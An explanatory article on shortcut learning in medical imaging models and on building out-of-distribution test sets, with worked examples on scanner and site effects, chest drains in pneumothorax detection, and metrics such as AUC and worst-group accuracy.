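# Designing out-of-distribution tests that expose shortcuts in medical imaging models

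## Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test set misses them

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes in an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of a patient and returns a judgement about it, most often whether a certain disease is present. Almost all such models today are deep neural networks, which learn a rule for recognising the disease from images that doctors have labelled as diseased or healthy. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Developers do not write the rule themselves, and they cannot simply read it off the trained network. To measure how good it is, they usually set aside a random share of the labelled images before training and count how many the model classifies correctly.

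A high score on an ordinary test set shows that a model's rule works on similar images, but not what the rule is. Medical images contain many features that correlate with disease but aren't signs of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that models have exploited: the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks on photographs of skin, the left and right markers on an X-ray, and chest drains. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and other conditions. A model that detects the tube will correctly identify many collapsed lungs, but only those that doctors already know about.

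Such a rule is a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails when an accidental cue stops accompanying the label. The intended solution is the rule the designers wanted, based on signs of the disease itself. A suspected cue is a recorded variable that the model may be using as a shortcut, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that other authors use the terms "spurious correlations", "confounders" or "Clever Hans behaviour" instead, the last after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

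### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the tests they pass and illustrates this with a toy problem. A network has to tell whether an image contains a white star or a white moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they have fewer white pixels.

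Some rules fail even on the training images. Answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel fails, for example, because moons contain white pixels too. Other rules overfit, which means they get the training images right but new images from the same source wrong. They fit peculiarities of the training images, in the extreme case by memorising them.

Developers use an ordinary test set to detect overfitting. This is called an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed", because the test cases come at random from the same source as the training cases. For example, a developer might shuffle 10,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, train a model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000.

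In the toy problem, at least three rules pass an ordinary test set: a network can classify by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. The three rules give the same answers because the cues occur together in every image that the source produces. If two rules *f* and *g* satisfy *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every image *x* that the source can produce, they will score the same on any sample from that source, however large. Adding test images only measures their common accuracy more precisely.

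An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, whose cases differ systematically from the training cases, can distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. For example, a model trained on scans from a hospital's old machine could be tested on scans from its new one. A distribution shift is any difference between the probability distributions behind the training and test data. Geirhos and colleagues shifted the location of stars and moons so that they no longer appeared only in their usual corners. Their simple three-layer network had easily classified test images from the same distribution as the training images (i.i.d.). On the shifted images it did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had been relying on location.

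| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | Test with location changed | Test with size changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape (intended solution) | passes | passes | passes | passes |

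Changing the size of the objects would have exposed a rule that counts pixels but left the location rule with a perfect score (last two columns), so an out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts whose cues it changes.

A person would also not call the location rule simple, since neither "left" nor "top" predicts the answer by itself and the network had to combine the two. How easy a rule is for a network to learn depends partly on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network would by design not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. The people who set the task wanted the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images singles out shape as the right basis for an answer. For a problem as complicated as diagnosis, people mostly cannot write down the intended solution, which is why they turned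 to machine learning.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources, the data and the way networks learn. The first source is regularities in the data that a network can exploit. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts cows. Networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Hospitals routinely produce similar regularities. A centre that specialises in a disease sees more of it, so any mark that the centre's equipment leaves on its images predicts the disease. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals in this way. Networks can also exploit patterns that people can't see, such as fine-grained patterns in the pixels.

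Geirhos and colleagues hold that large datasets rarely remove these accidental correlations. This is to be expected when the source of the data doesn't change, because if nine in ten diseased scans come from one hospital in a sample of a thousand, about nine in ten will in a sample of a million. They extend the claim to datasets that are varied as well as large, but there it rests on experience with photographs and text, not on a proof. They also cite cases in which researchers blocked one particular shortcut by altering the training data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe greater diversity of training data as the only remedy that had made significant progress before their own. Pessimism is therefore much better founded about size than about variety.

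The other source is discriminative learning, which trains a network only to tell classes apart, so the network can use any feature that separates them. Networks trained on photographs, for instance, rely heavily on surface texture and will classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Li and colleagues describe how training produces such a rule. The network receives a penalty for each wrong or low-confidence answer, and the size of the penalty determines the next adjustment. Once an accidental cue lets the network classify most cases correctly and confidently, the penalty on those cases shrinks to almost nothing, which leaves little pressure to learn anything else about them. The network can memorise the few cases where the cue misleads.

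If this account is right, a model that has to learn more than the difference between classes should lose less accuracy out of distribution. Li and colleagues tested this with generative classifiers, which learn what the images of each class look like as a whole and then pick the class under which a new image is most probable. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, consists of microscope images of tissue, with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. The standard classifier's accuracy dropped from 95.2% on the i.i.d. test to 78.3% at the new hospital, while the generative classifier's dropped from 98.3% to 90.8%. These results fit the account, but Li and colleagues call them noisy, the two classifiers differ in architecture as well as in training objective, and the generative classifier still lost 7.5 points.

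Nobody can yet predict which correlations a network will learn in training, a question that *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes as open. In its experiments, shortcut learning was spread throughout the network. Early layers mostly encoded the accidental cue, while deep layers mostly lost the proper one. Inspecting a single layer is therefore not enough to determine whether a model has learned a shortcut.

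### Two scores

Most results in this field are reported as one of two numbers. The first is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which applies to models that give each case a score. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in three of the four diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that scores cases at random has an expected AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every diseased case above every healthy case has an AUC of 1.

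Balanced accuracy applies once the model has committed itself to a yes or a no. It is accuracy averaged over the classes, which for two classes means

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model detects and specificity the share of healthy cases that it clears. Plain accuracy flatters a model when disease is rare. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the extreme case: where the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is 1%, a rule that calls everybody healthy has an accuracy of 0.990 and a balanced accuracy of 0.500.

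Neither number changes if only the prevalence changes and the model treats diseased and healthy cases as before. This makes test sets easier to compare, but it hides how often a positive result is correct, which matters in a clinic. Baygin and colleagues computed this share for a test with fixed sensitivity and specificity, and it fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as the prevalence went from one in two to one in a thousand. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a model will be in screening, because even a low false alarm rate produces a great many false alarms.

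A model can score well on an ordinary test set by using only a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals each contribute a thousand scans, and 80% of the patients at one have the disease, compared with 20% at the other. On an i.i.d. test from the pooled scans, a model that recognises only the hospital reaches a balanced accuracy and an AUC of 0.80. Within either hospital its AUC is exactly 0.5, because every patient there gets the same score. Choosing a better metric for the pooled test would not help. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations that more than 70 experts agreed on, similarly notes that models with nearly identical test accuracy may behave very differently on data from another distribution.

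### What an MRI scan records

In brain imaging, the scanner is one of the most likely accidental cues because of how magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) works. *How Does an MRI Machine Work?*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the body is full of protons, mostly in its water, and that each behaves like a tiny bar magnet. The machine's magnetic field lines some of them up. A pulse of radio waves tips them out of line, and they give off a signal as they swing back. Additional magnetic fields, which vary from place to place, make it possible to locate the source of each part of the signal, and after many repetitions a computer assembles a three-dimensional image. Protons swing back at different speeds in different surroundings, which lets doctors tell the brain's grey matter from its white matter, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*, a fact sheet from NIBIB,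 part of the US National Institutes of Health.

The brightness of a point in an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit and depends on the machine as well as the tissue. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) lists what can differ: the manufacturer, the strength of the magnet (from 0.55 to 7 tesla), the coils that receive the signal, the pattern of pulses, and the software that turns signals into an image and then smooths and corrects it. Operators also choose the flip angle (how far the pulse tips the protons), the repetition time (the interval between pulses) and the echo time (the wait before the machine records the signal). *Solving the Pervasive Problem of Protocol Non-Compliance in MRI* explains that the flip angle alters the strength of the signal, while the two timings alter how different tissues show up. Yang and colleagues add that even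 identical settings do not guarantee identical images, because manufacturers implement the pulses differently and operators cannot change most of those details.

How much the scanner matters depends on what is measured. *A Comparative Study of Consistency on 1.5-T to 3.0-T Magnetic Resonance Imaging* compared 17 brain regions in 30 patients, each scanned on three scanners. Three regions differed between scanners of the same field strength, and twelve differed between scanners of different field strengths. Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, scanned 20 healthy volunteers on six 3-tesla scanners each, from three manufacturers, with settings matched as closely as practical. For a number of measures, one person's results varied as much between scanners as different people's results did on a single scanner.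 This problem was milder for standard anatomical images than for scans of brain activity or water diffusion. Both studies compared measures that software had extracted from the scans, but a neural network often receives the image itself, which may contain further traces of the scanner.

### Sites, cohorts and foundation models

Researchers usually record all this under one label, the site, which is the place where a scan was made. The label covers the scanner, its settings and the people recruited there. Yang and colleagues distinguish measurement bias, which comes from differences in equipment, from sampling bias, which comes from differences in age, sex, ethnicity or illness. The site label combines the two, so if a memory clinic scans elderly patients on an old machine and a university scans students on a new one, the label reflects both the difference in age and the difference in machines.

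A cohort is a group of people recruited and scanned under one study plan, at one or several sites. Sharing a plan reduces the differences between sites but doesn't remove them. For example, the HEALthy Brain and Childhood Development study, a cohort that follows American children from infancy, has 27 recruitment sites. *Harmonization mitigates diffusion MRI scanner effects in infancy* (2026) reports that the study's diffusion scans share the same repetition and echo times, but they come from six scanner models and the flip angle varies between machines.

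Developers pretrain a foundation model on a large, broad set of images so that others can reuse it for many tasks. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can freeze the model's weights and train only a small classifier on its features. Any trace of the scanner in those features is then available to every classifier trained on them. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that site was easier to recover from the features of brain-MRI foundation models than any clinical attribute it tested.

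## Deciding what should change and what counts as the right answer

Any test set that differs systematically from the training data is out of distribution, even one made of blank images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore named three conditions for a good test. It should involve a clear distribution shift, it should have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should struggle with it. For medical images, the first two conditions need more detail than Geirhos and colleagues gave, and the third can mislead test designers.

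### A clear distribution shift

Let *X* be the image and *Y* the label. A distribution shift occurs whenever P(*X*, *Y*) differs between the training and test data, but this definition doesn't identify what changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) breaks the distribution into parts by adding a variable *Z*, the patient's true anatomy, which the image records imperfectly.

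The breakdown depends on how the label came about. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. The result of a biopsy would have been the same, because the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the reverse. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would have been different, because the radiologist drew it by looking at the image. This gives two factorisations, in which P(*A* | *B*) means the probability of *A* given *B*:

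disease causes image: P(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = P(*Y*) · P(*Z* | *Y*) · P(*X* | *Z*)

image causes label: P(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = P(*Z*) · P(*X* | *Z*) · P(*Y* | *X*)

Each factor can change while the others stay the same, and Castro and colleagues have a name for each change.

| Shift | What changes | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | P(*X* given *Z*) | both | another scanner, resolution or protocol |
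| Prevalence | P(*Y*) | disease causes image | a different balance of cases and controls |
| Manifestation | P(*Z* given *Y*) | disease causes image | the disease alters the anatomy differently |
| Population | P(*Z*) | image causes label | different ages, sexes or ethnicities |
| Annotation | P(*Y* given *X*) | image causes label | another grading policy, less experienced annotators |

It matters which factor changes, because a model can make errors after a shift without having used a shortcut. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. At a hospital where half of the patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of having it. At a second hospital, where one in ten has it, the chance is 31%. A model that learned the first figure will overstate the risk at the second hospital, even though it relies on a real sign of disease.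 Under annotation shift, the two hospitals would label the same image differently, and Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than relabelling some of the data.

Different shifts also need different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that developers can often correct for a change in prevalence by adjusting the model's outputs, but that the same adjustment may do serious damage if the scanner changed instead.

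Real test sets usually mix several shifts. For retinal photographs, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) follows the common practice of training on one public dataset and testing on two others, and it lists scanner, prevalence and population as all changing at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* finds all five of Castro's shifts relevant to its data. In its test sets, 36 of 78 cases were malignant at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a set from iCAD. Patients were also younger at Emory than at Duke, and older in the iCAD set. All the models did worse outside Duke, but the drop alone could not show which of these differences was responsible.

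For a shortcut test, the most important change is one that Castro's table does not list separately. Let *A* be the suspected cue, for example whether a chest drain is visible. Then

P(*X*, *Y*, *A*) = P(*Y*) · P(*A* | *Y*) · P(*X* | *Y*, *A*).

A shortcut through *A* helps in training because P(*A* | *Y*) differs between diseased and healthy patients. The cleanest test changes only this factor. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* illustrates such a shift with a two-by-two table of cue and label, in which the correlation is positive in the training data and negative in the test data. A test set can differ greatly from the training set without such a change. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of spurious correlations, gives the example of an older benchmark whose test images are several years newer than its training images but do not reverse the training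 correlations.

### Detecting a shift

People can't always see a distribution shift, so Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the method. Researchers label every image by dataset instead of by diagnosis, train the classifier on half of each dataset, and evaluate it on the other half. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 200 held-out images, 100 from each dataset, 120 correct answers would be good evidence of a shift, because chance alone produces a result that far from 100 less than 1% of the time. Researchers can then look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the test set, which often show what changed.

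The method needs a lot of images. With 100 test images, it detected 21% of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues simulated, and with 10,000 it detected 67%. Other detectors compare a model's outputs or internal features between the datasets, but they also miss some shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners in a set of 250 mammography exams and tested whether detectors noticed, using a model that graded breast density. Comparing the model's outputs detected the change 25% of the time, whereas nearly every comparison of features detected it at least 80% of the time.

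A detected shift may not matter. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their tests easily detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate on the new angles. They even found a shift in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits supposedly split at random into training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this did not harm the model.

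In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed shifts that could not affect a model's predictions. The last layer of their chest X-ray models turns 1,024 internal features into 18 outputs by weighted sums, so the features can change in many ways whose effects cancel out in every output. They made such changes at three strengths in two models. A statistical comparison of the features detected the shift in all six cases, although no output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Because they altered the features directly rather than the images, this shows that a detectable shift can leave the outputs essentially unchanged, but not how often that would happen in hospitals.

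A stable average score can also hide a problem with one disease, so it isn't enough to show that a shift is harmless. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their detector picked up the first wave of COVID-19, after a delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed. But when they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, scores for individual diseases changed more than the averages did.

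Failure to detect a shift is also weak evidence, particularly for shortcut tests. Suppose half the patients in each dataset have a collapsed lung and half have a chest drain. In the training set, most of the drains are in patients with collapsed lungs, while in the test set most are in patients without them. Because each feature is equally common in both datasets, a classifier can tell the datasets apart only by recognising both features and learning how they combine. This shift is ideal for exposing the shortcut but very hard to detect from the images. Counting how often the cue accompanies each label gives better evidence that a test meets the condition.

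### A well-defined intended solution

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs and tested on white noise, where the shift is obvious but no answer is right. The closest medical equivalent is an image that doesn't contain the information needed for its label. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's report may draw on blood tests and other results as well as the scan. Some labels taken from such reports will describe things that nobody could find in the image, and a model that often gets those cases right is probably using something other than signs of the disease. In brain disease, the diagnosis itself is often uncertain.

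Even with perfect labels, people can disagree about which rule the model should use. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In their toy problem everybody would choose shape, but in medicine people disagree about whether models should use age and sex, which they can often infer from an image.

One position is that age and sex are clinical evidence like any other. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, note that breast cancer is more common in women and that age is linked to the risk of many diseases, so a model that ignores them may be less accurate. Age and sex can also change what an image means. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* describes a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease only from brain shrinkage. Such a model may do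 worse on younger patients with the disease and on healthy older people. On this view, removing age from the model would remove part of the intended solution.

The opposing position is that a diagnosis should rest on signs of the disease in this particular patient. A model that relies on sex will tend to miss breast cancer in men, who are already at risk of a late diagnosis. The correlation between sex and disease may also reflect who was recruited more than biology, and may not hold at the next hospital. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* takes this position, treating sex as a confounder when the task is to find pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

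As a compromise, Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of age or sex that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and let the user decide what is considerable. To look for such effects, they trained models to detect effusion and predict age from the same internal features. They strengthened or reversed the training signal from the age task to produce 125 models that contained different amounts of information about age. They then checked whether models with more age information also had error rates that varied more with age. The relationship was weak in the original data (a rank correlation of 0.22). The correlation rose to 0.67 when they removed cases so that patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without, and it was no longer significant when they balanced the ages.

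These experiments also show that finding age information in a model's features is not enough to show that the model uses age as a shortcut. In a separate dataset of skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's features contained a lot of information about age, and its error rates varied with age. But changing the amount of age information made no significant difference to this variation in error rates, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients.

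The weak point of the compromise is that performance depends on the test data. The average AUC for effusion was 0.882 with the original data and 0.901 with the artificially widened age gap, because age helped more. If developers measure performance only on data with the same accidental gap, they can mistake a shortcut for useful evidence.

The dispute is easier to settle once the designers state how doctors will use the model. Suppose a patient's age triples the odds of a disease and the signs in the image quadruple them. If the two are independent evidence, the odds should rise twelvefold, so a model that works alone should use both. But if the model counts age and a doctor then counts it again, the odds rise 36-fold. A model that advises a doctor who knows the patient's age should therefore report only what the image adds.

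Whether the model may use a cue also affects the design of the test. If older patients usually have the disease, a model that weights age correctly will lose accuracy on a test set where the younger patients have it, and so would a good doctor. Reversing the correlation is therefore fair only if the designers have decided that the model should not use the cue at all. If they disagree, they can compare diseased and healthy patients of the same age. A rule that uses only age then has an AUC of 0.5, while a rule that also uses signs of disease keeps whatever accuracy those signs provide.

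### The condition that current models struggle

Geirhos and colleagues justify this condition by arguing that researchers have limited time and many conceivable tests are uninteresting. They also expect tests to need replacing. For example, the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, came under scrutiny when language models began to do suspiciously well on it, and it turned out to contain shortcuts. The condition is sensible advice on where to direct research, but a poor rule for choosing medical test cases.

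Choosing test cases because models fail on them concentrates labelling errors in the test set. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images carry the wrong label, and a model correctly identifies the condition of 95% of patients, whether or not their images are labelled correctly. It will appear to fail on the 190 mislabelled images it gets right and the 490 correctly labelled images it gets wrong. Wrong labels make up 2% of the full set but 28% of these apparent failures. If the designers keep only images on which two such models appear to fail, and the models' mistakes are independent, the share rises to 88%. Real models share many mistakes, so the actual share would fall between 28% and 88%. Images that nobody could classify will accumulate in the same way.

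Choosing test cases because a model failed on them can also create new correlations. A model that relies entirely on chest drains fails on images that show a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. In a test set made of these failures, the opposite rule, that a drain means no collapsed lung and no drain means a collapsed lung, would score 100%. Castro and colleagues call this selection bias, which arises when selection depends on the image and the label together. They discuss it for training data and give curated benchmarks as an example, but the same reasoning applies to test sets. To avoid it, designers can choose cases by their recorded cue and label before running any model. If they recheck labels, they should include cases that the models got right and hide the models' answers from the reviewers.

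A test that every model passes may still be necessary. A hospital that replaces its scanner needs to know whether its model still works, so a passing result is as useful as a failing one. The next version of the model may also fail a test that this one passed.

A better requirement is that a model that relies on the shortcut would fail the test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports such a failure. When the researchers made the accidental correlation in the training data extreme, ordinary models relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was flipped. Models in actual use don't have to fail such a test to justify running it, because whether they fail is what the test is meant to find out.

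### A specification for pneumothorax and chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Suppose a hospital wants a model that alerts doctors to cases they have not yet noticed. The model should not use a chest drain as evidence, because doctors insert drains only after they have found a problem. The right answer is "yes" if the air is present when the X-ray is taken and "no" if the lung has fully re-expanded, even if the drain is still in place. Radiologists label the images this way without knowing the model's answers. Before the model runs, they exclude any image they cannot label with confidence.

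The suspected cue is a visible chest drain, which the radiologists record for every image. The test changes how often a drain accompanies a pneumothorax. For example, in the usual arrangement, which resembles the training data, 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without one might have a drain. In the balanced arrangement, both figures would be 50%. In the reversed arrangement, 10% of patients with a pneumothorax and 80% of those without one would have a drain.

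In every arrangement, half the patients have a pneumothorax, and the designers match the groups with and without a drain for hospital, scanner, age, sex and the patient's position. They also match the size of the pneumothorax, because doctors often leave small ones undrained. Otherwise, a model might do worse on undrained cases only because a small pneumothorax is harder to see.

The table gives the percentage of patients that each decision rule would classify correctly in each of the four groups, and the rule's balanced accuracy in the three arrangements. It assumes that lung signs give the right answer 90% of the time. Monitoring wires represent a cue that nobody recorded. They are present in 70% of patients with a pneumothorax and 30% of the others, whether or not the patient has a drain.

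| Decision rule | Pneumothorax, drain | Pneumothorax, no drain | No pneumothorax, drain | No pneumothorax, no drain | Usual | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| Drain or lung signs | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 89.5 | 70 | 54.5 |
| Monitoring wires only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Lung signs only (intended solution) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

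In the usual arrangement, a model that answers "yes" to either a drain or lung signs scores only half a point below the intended solution. It does as well as the intended solution on patients without a drain, so a test that only left out the drains would not expose it. Testing on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax would. The rule based on wires scores the same in every arrangement, and these results alone cannot distinguish it from a weak version of the intended solution.

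The three balanced accuracies are weighted averages of the four group results, so the designers should report each group's result. They also need enough patients in each group, because a measured accuracy of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 250 patients and about 12 with 25.

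## Test sets made by selecting cases

A hospital can often build a shortcut test from images it already holds if someone has recorded the suspected cue for each one. Crossing the cue with the label sorts the images into four cells: diseased with the cue, diseased without it, healthy with it and healthy without it. When a shortcut is available, most training images fall into the two cells where cue and label agree. The test designers choose how many images to take from each cell, then select them at random within it. Random selection does not systematically change how the images within a cell look, so only P(*A* | *Y*), the link between cue *A* and label *Y*, differs from the training data.

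In a balanced set, the cue is equally common among diseased and healthy patients, so it carries no information about the label. In a reversed set, the cue is more common among healthy patients if it was more common among diseased patients in training.

### Two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B contribute 1,000 scans each, and 40% of the patients at A have the disease, compared with 5% at B. A model has learned only to recognise the hospital, and it scores every scan from A as 1 and every scan from B as 0.

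The pooled scans come from 450 diseased and 1,550 healthy patients, which makes 697,500 diseased-healthy pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly when the diseased patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in 400 × 950 = 380,000 pairs. It produces a tie when both patients come from the same hospital, which happens in 400 × 600 + 50 × 950 = 287,500 pairs, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500 = 0.75, although the model uses no sign of the disease.

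| Test set | Diseased, A | Healthy, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, B | AUC of the hospital-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 400 | 600 | 50 | 950 | 0.75 |
| Hospital A alone | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hospital B alone | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 400 | 600 | 50 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Prevalences swapped | 50 | 950 | 400 | 600 | 0.25 |
| Swapped, using only existing scans | 30 | 570 | 50 | 75 | 0.25 |

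A set is balanced if prevalence is the same at both hospitals, even if the four cells differ in size. The designers can therefore keep every scan from A and every diseased patient from B, and drop 875 healthy patients from B. Using four cells of 50 would also balance the set, but it would discard 1,800 scans.

Swapping the prevalences at full size would require 400 diseased patients from B, which has only 50. The last row shows a smaller set with the swapped prevalences, 5% at A and 40% at B. It keeps 725 of the 2,000 scans, only 80 of them from diseased patients.

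If the designers report balanced accuracy, they don't have to discard any scans. They can measure the model's accuracy in each cell using all the available scans, then weight the four results to match any mix of cells, although the smallest cell still limits the precision of the estimate.

Rare cases are also valuable for training. If the designers reserve all 50 diseased patients from B for the test, every patient from B in the training data will be healthy, which strengthens the shortcut that the test is meant to find. They can avoid this by splitting the scans into five parts and training five models, each on four of the parts, then testing each model on the remaining part. Each model then trains on about 40 of the 50 patients, and the five tests together cover all 50.

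### Chest drains and other hidden subgroups

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found one in 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, although the patients without drains most needed a diagnosis.

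The errors only suggested which cue to record. The radiologist labelled both the cases the model got right and those it got wrong, which avoids the selection bias of building a test only from failures.

The result is strong evidence that the overall AUC overstated the model's usefulness, but weaker evidence that the drain was the reason. The drained collapses may have been larger. The comparison patients also probably differed between the groups, because if the model had to separate both groups from the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. If everyone in a comparison has a drain, detecting it doesn't help the model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that a positive result was correct 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without, but these percentages depend on both the model and how common collapsed lungs are in each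 group.

The 2019 paper does not report specificity for patients who have a drain but whose lung has re-expanded, the subgroup that would best show whether the model relies on drains.

Hidden stratification, the paper's term for unlabelled subgroups with different results, doesn't always involve a shortcut. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Subtle fractures are hard to see and cervical ones were fairly rare in the data, which can explain the lower detection rates without a misleading cue.

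### Scoring the worst cell

An average can hide a failure like this, so designers often report the accuracy of the worst cell. If the hospital-only model labels every patient from A diseased and every patient from B healthy, its overall accuracy on the pooled scans is 67.5%, but its worst-cell accuracy is zero because it misses every diseased patient at B. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO, a training method that applies the same idea by optimising a model for whichever group it does worst on.

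Comparing cells with the same label gives a clue to why a model failed in the worst cell, which that cell's result alone doesn't show. A model that treats a drain as evidence of disease will answer "yes" more often when there is a drain, so its sensitivity will be higher and its specificity lower in patients with drains. If images with drains were merely harder to read, both would probably be lower. Comparing a diseased cell with a healthy one is less useful, because a stricter cutoff improves accuracy in both healthy cells and reduces it in both diseased ones.

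Small cells make all of these comparisons imprecise. If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* patients, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A sensitivity of 0.80 measured on the 50 diseased patients from hospital B has a margin of about 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.69 and 0.91. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 246 diseased patients. At a prevalence of 5%, the hospital would have to scan about 4,900 people to find them. The difference in sensitivity between two cells is less certain than either result alone. With 246 diseased patients in each cell and a sensitivity of about 0.80 in both, the margin on the difference is 0.07, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 492 per cell.

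The formula is unreliable for near-perfect results. If a model gets all 50 patients right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model that errs on 6% of such patients would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The formula also assumes independent cases, so *n* should be the number of patients, not images. One test set in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, for example, has 2,183 chest X-rays from only 827 patients. Even a correct margin covers only chance differences in which patients ended up in the cell, not variation between cohorts.

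The lowest of several uncertain accuracy estimates tends to fall below the true accuracy for its cell. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 in each of four cells, with 50 patients per cell. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 0.74, so a score of 0.74 in the worst cell would not be a sign of a shortcut. With eight such cells, the lowest would average about 0.72. Designers should therefore name the cells they are concerned about before seeing any results, and check any bad cell they find by searching on new patients. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends routinely reporting sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals for each subgroup alongside the overall AUC.

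### Sex and age in chest X-rays

A model may fail in one cell because it uses a shortcut or because those patients are harder to classify. One way to tell which is to create the shortcut deliberately. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of models on sets of similar size. One model in each pair was trained on a skewed set, where a patient characteristic such as sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, and the other on an unskewed set, where the characteristic was unrelated to the diagnosis. They then tested both models on the same balanced set.

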